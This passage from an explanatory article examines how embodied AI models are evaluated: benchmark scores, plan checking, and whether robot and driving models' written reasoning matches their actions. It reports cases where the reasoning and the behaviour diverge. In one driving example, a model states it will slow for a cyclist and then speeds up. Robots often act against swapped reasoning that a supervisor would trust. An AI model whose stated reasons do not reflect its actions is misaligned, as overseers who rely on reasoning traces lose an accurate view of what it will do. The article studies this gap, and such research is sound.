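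NVIDIA's full training raised the score of the model behind Cosmos-Reason1-7B only from 57.6% to 62.0% on RoboFail, but from 38.0% to 73.5% on BridgeData V2. NVIDIA attributes the RoboFail result to a lack of similar training examples, and reports that the model missed visual details and overthought unfamiliar questions. This supports the suspicion that familiarity with the data explains part of the embodied gains.

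Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the opposite pattern in NVIDIA's tests. It scored 67.0% on RoboFail, the highest of the models compared, but 25.0% on BridgeData V2, exactly the score expected from random guessing. Noticing an obstacle and choosing a small movement seem to be different abilities, and an average across embodied benchmarks combines them.

### Choosing, planning and doing

Testers can ask a model to choose an action from a list, write a plan or carry out the task.

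| Evidence | What success certifies | How it can succeed for the wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing from a list | The model can pick out the recorded action | It rules out absurd options, or knows how such tasks usually go |
| Writing a plan that a program checks | The steps are possible in that order and reach the goal, as far as the program can tell | It recites a standard plan, and the program lacks the obstacle that would block it |
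| Carrying out the task | The robot reached the goal under the conditions tested | It repeats a movement that suits the scene, or gets lucky |

To check a plan, a program needs a list of what each action requires and what it changes. Pouring from a kettle, for example, requires the robot to be holding a kettle with water in it. The program starts from the state of the scene, applies each step in turn and stops at the first one whose requirements are not met. This method accepts plans that handle the groceries in any order, and a random list of steps will rarely pass. But it can't show that the robot can physically carry out a step, such as gripping a wet handle.

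Another method compares the robot's intended movement with an expert's, without carrying it out. *Static and Plugged* (2025) gives 100 points for a distance of up to 1 millimetre from the expert's movement, none for 1 metre or more, and a logarithmic score in between. An error of 1 centimetre would get about 67 points and one of 10 centimetres about 33. This method again treats a single answer as correct, so a robot that reaches around a cup from the left loses points if the expert went right.

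Having the robot carry out the task avoids that problem, but a success rate alone doesn't show how the robot succeeded or failed. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) found that most of one model's successes were high quality when it picked up objects but low quality when it moved one object near another.

A robot can also make better decisions without its success rate rising. In one set of trials in *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026), changing the training demonstrations cut the share of trials in which the robot committed to the wrong target from 79.7% to 43.5%. Success rose from 11.6% to 36.2% on a lenient measure but stayed at 10.1% on a strict one.

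### Question-answering scores and task success

*VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vision-language models that score higher on question-answering tests also control robots better, as they should if those tests measure what robots need. The researchers turned nine vision-language models into vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. They added less than 1% new parameters to each, trained them all on the same robot data and ran them in three simulators.

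They then compared the results with each model's general question-answering ability. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives an approximate 95% range for a correlation based on nine models.

| Simulator | Measure | Lowest to highest | Correlation with question answering | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvin | Tasks completed out of five | 3.10 to 4.14 | 0.84 | 0.39 to 0.97 |
| SimplerEnv | Success rate | 44.8% to 60.4% | −0.36 | −0.83 to 0.40 |
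| Libero | Success rate | 43.0% to 55.8% | −0.19 | −0.76 to 0.54 |

The SimplerEnv result matters most here because those robots trained on BridgeData V2, which also supplies next-action questions to PAI-Bench-U. Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine models, performed best. But each model had only 96 trials, so its score has a margin of error of about 10 points, and only 16 points separate the best model from the worst. That much noise would make a real correlation look weaker than it is.

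The 0.84 correlation on Calvin is less impressive than it looks, because most of it probably comes from the gap between the six Qwen models and the other three, which all did worse. Among the Qwen models, the one with 2 billion parameters did best, ahead of one with 30 billion. Zhang and colleagues also had to estimate the ability of the three non-Qwen models from narrower tests, and marked those scores down.

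Later studies disagree about how well question-answering scores predict success in robot simulators. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.154 with SimplerEnv success, but it uses eight models from the same study, so it is not independent confirmation. *Robobench* (2025) compares scores for specific embodied abilities with Calvin and Libero results, also for eight models. It finds that the scores have some predictive value, but the most predictive ability differs between the two simulators. With eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, and comparing several abilities makes a high correlation more likely to appear by chance.

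In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues trained models on embodied questions before converting the models to control robots. Training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 667,000 questions about real robot recordings improved its score on that dataset's own test by 60%, but the robot completed 3.76 Calvin tasks on average, compared with 3.86 without the extra training. None of the seven kinds of extra training they tried improved on the original models. The losses were small, so the training was probably useless rather than harmful.

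The researchers trace the problem to vision, arguing that answering questions and controlling a gripper need different visual information. Qwen2.5-VL-3B completed only 2.86 tasks when they kept its vision component fixed during robot training. Pretraining still matters a great deal, since the same model completed 1.38 tasks when it started from random parameters.

Question answering may still matter for robots despite these results. The converted models produce movements without writing any text, so the study tests whether a model is a good starting point for control. In a robot where one model chooses the next subtask and another carries it out, better answers to next-action questions might still help. The question-answering average also covers 18 general benchmarks, which don't include PAI-Bench-U.

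### When a model gives a reason and then acts

Some vision-language-action models write a reasoning trace before they output an action. Checking whether the trace agrees with the action is harder than comparing two multiple-choice answers, because the action is a path through space.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving model built on Cosmos-Reason, is trained using fixed rules that check whether its reasoning matches its planned path. The model writes its reasoning and predicts the car's path for about the next six seconds. A program converts the path into simple labels such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended behaviour from the reasoning trace, and gives a reward of 1 if the two agree on both speed and steering. It gives 0 if they don't, or if it can't identify an intention. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning, which also rewarded good reasoning and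 good paths, improved agreement by 37%.

The rule checks what the car does but not why. A trace that reads "slow down for the red light" passes if the car slows down, even when the light is green and the car is slowing for a cyclist.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) also check the reasons. Their driving model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, states a decision and predicts a path. Gemini 3.1 Pro then checks five links between these parts. The table gives the percentage of responses that passed each check on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany.

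| Link | Trained by imitation (%) | Then rewarded for accurate paths (%) | Rewarded for paths and consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description matches the scene | 48.0 | 51.7 | 69.2 |
| Justification follows from the description | 68.5 | 72.7 | 86.4 |
| Decision follows from the justification | 95.1 | 95.5 | 97.3 |
| Path carries out the decision | 60.1 | 73.6 | 82.5 |
| Path fits the justification | 43.2 | 59.1 | 71.1 |
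| All five | 27.7 | 43.4 | 61.4 |

After training for accurate paths, about a quarter of the predicted paths did not carry out the stated decision, and two in five did not fit the stated justification. A judge that read only the justification and decision would find little wrong, because the decision nearly always follows from the justification.

Rewarding accurate paths without rewarding consistency improved all five links. Adding the consistency reward improved them further but increased the average path error by about 4%. The gain in consistency may be overstated, because the reward model was trained on Gemini's judgements and Gemini also did the final scoring. On a sample of 100 traces, Gemini's judgements matched the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link.

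Other researchers also consider the result of the action. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) generates several candidate movements for each piece of reasoning and rewards those whose motion and predicted consequences match the reasoning. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines a mismatch as a gap between a written plan and the physical outcome. This would include a robot that plans to lift a sponge, reaches for it and drops it, even though the plan correctly described what the robot was trying to do. Testers should therefore score the attempted movement and its outcome separately.

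*DualVLA* (2025) uses GPT-4o to grade a robot's reasoning and intentions alongside its success. The judge has access to whether the robot succeeded, which could bias it in the same way as access to the right answer to a question.

### When someone changes the reasoning

Reasoning can agree with a robot's movements without having guided them. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested whether it guided them in DeepThinkVLA, a robot model that writes new reasoning before each group of ten movements. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They counted how often the robot completed the original task over 600 simulated trials for each row.

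| Instruction | Reasoning | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3 |
| Correct | Objects swapped | 76.5 |
| Objects swapped | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5 |
| Objects swapped | Correct reasoning restored | 59.3 |

Restoring the correct reasoning recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 points lost to the wrong instruction, so the text clearly affects the robot's actions but does not fully control them. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that success would end up 5 to 15 points below normal, but it ended up 38 points below. With a correct instruction and swapped reasoning, the robot still did the right task in about three-quarters of trials, even though a supervisor who read the reasoning would have expected it to go for the wrong object.

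The effect also depends on the task. These trials used a part of Libero where ten tasks share one scene, so the robot can identify its task only from language. In the other three parts, swapping objects in the reasoning lowered success by only 3 to 6 points. One of these parts is the set of long tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, where the scene largely determines the task. A robot can therefore succeed there with little understanding of the instruction, which may be one reason question-answering scores did not predict success on those tasks.

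Other models vary in how much their reasoning affects their actions. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment in which the robot model GraspVLA was given reasoning that conflicted with its instructions. It completed the task described in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in the instructions. They also cite the work that introduced embodied chain-of-thought, in which human corrections to the reasoning raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. Being able to correct a robot this way is a practical benefit that a success rate does not measure.

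### Whether task success is enough

Someone who buys a robot to load a dishwasher wants clean dishes and may see no reason to grade its explanations. Foutter and colleagues found some support for this view when they compared two versions of the Alpamayo driving model on 200 scenes. Reinforcement learning often improved the predicted path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

Success rates are weak evidence about rare failures. If a robot completes n trials without failing, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. A hundred perfect trials are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3%, and showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 perfect trials. If the robot's reasoning named the wrong object in ten of the first hundred trials, an engineer could investigate before the robot failed. But this helps only if the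 reasoning affects the robot's movements, which has to be tested for each model.

Foutter and colleagues tested whether training for consistency helps in rare situations by adding hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. The model trained for consistency recognised the hazard and acted on it in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but a difference of two scenes is weak evidence that consistent reasoning transfers to new situations.

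Scored separately, the consistency-trained model's reasoning responded to the hazard in 12 scenes and its path in 21. If the two were unrelated, both would respond in the same scene about four times, and the model met the joint standard in five scenes. That standard requires more than both responding, but the reasoning was still a poor guide to what the car would do in the scenes where a warning would be most useful. In one of them, a model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then sped up.

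These were also open-loop tests, in which the model predicts a path but does not drive, so its mistakes can't build up. *Alpamayo-R1* includes closed-loop tests, in which a simulated car follows the predicted path and the model makes its next prediction from the resulting situation. The reasoning model left the road 35% less often than a version that only predicted paths, and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users. There were only 75 scenarios, so these percentages could reflect small differences in counts. For example, if the path-only version had 12 close encounters, the reasoning model had three fewer.

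Those gains may come from training on explanations rather than from writing them while driving. To separate the two, testers would have to run the same trained model with its reasoning switched off.

Testers can also investigate why a robot acted by changing the scene, as they do with question-answering models. In an example from Foutter and colleagues, a car changes lanes because a fallen tree blocks the road, so it should go straight when the tree is removed. This test works even on a model that writes no text, but a reasoning trace can suggest which detail to change.
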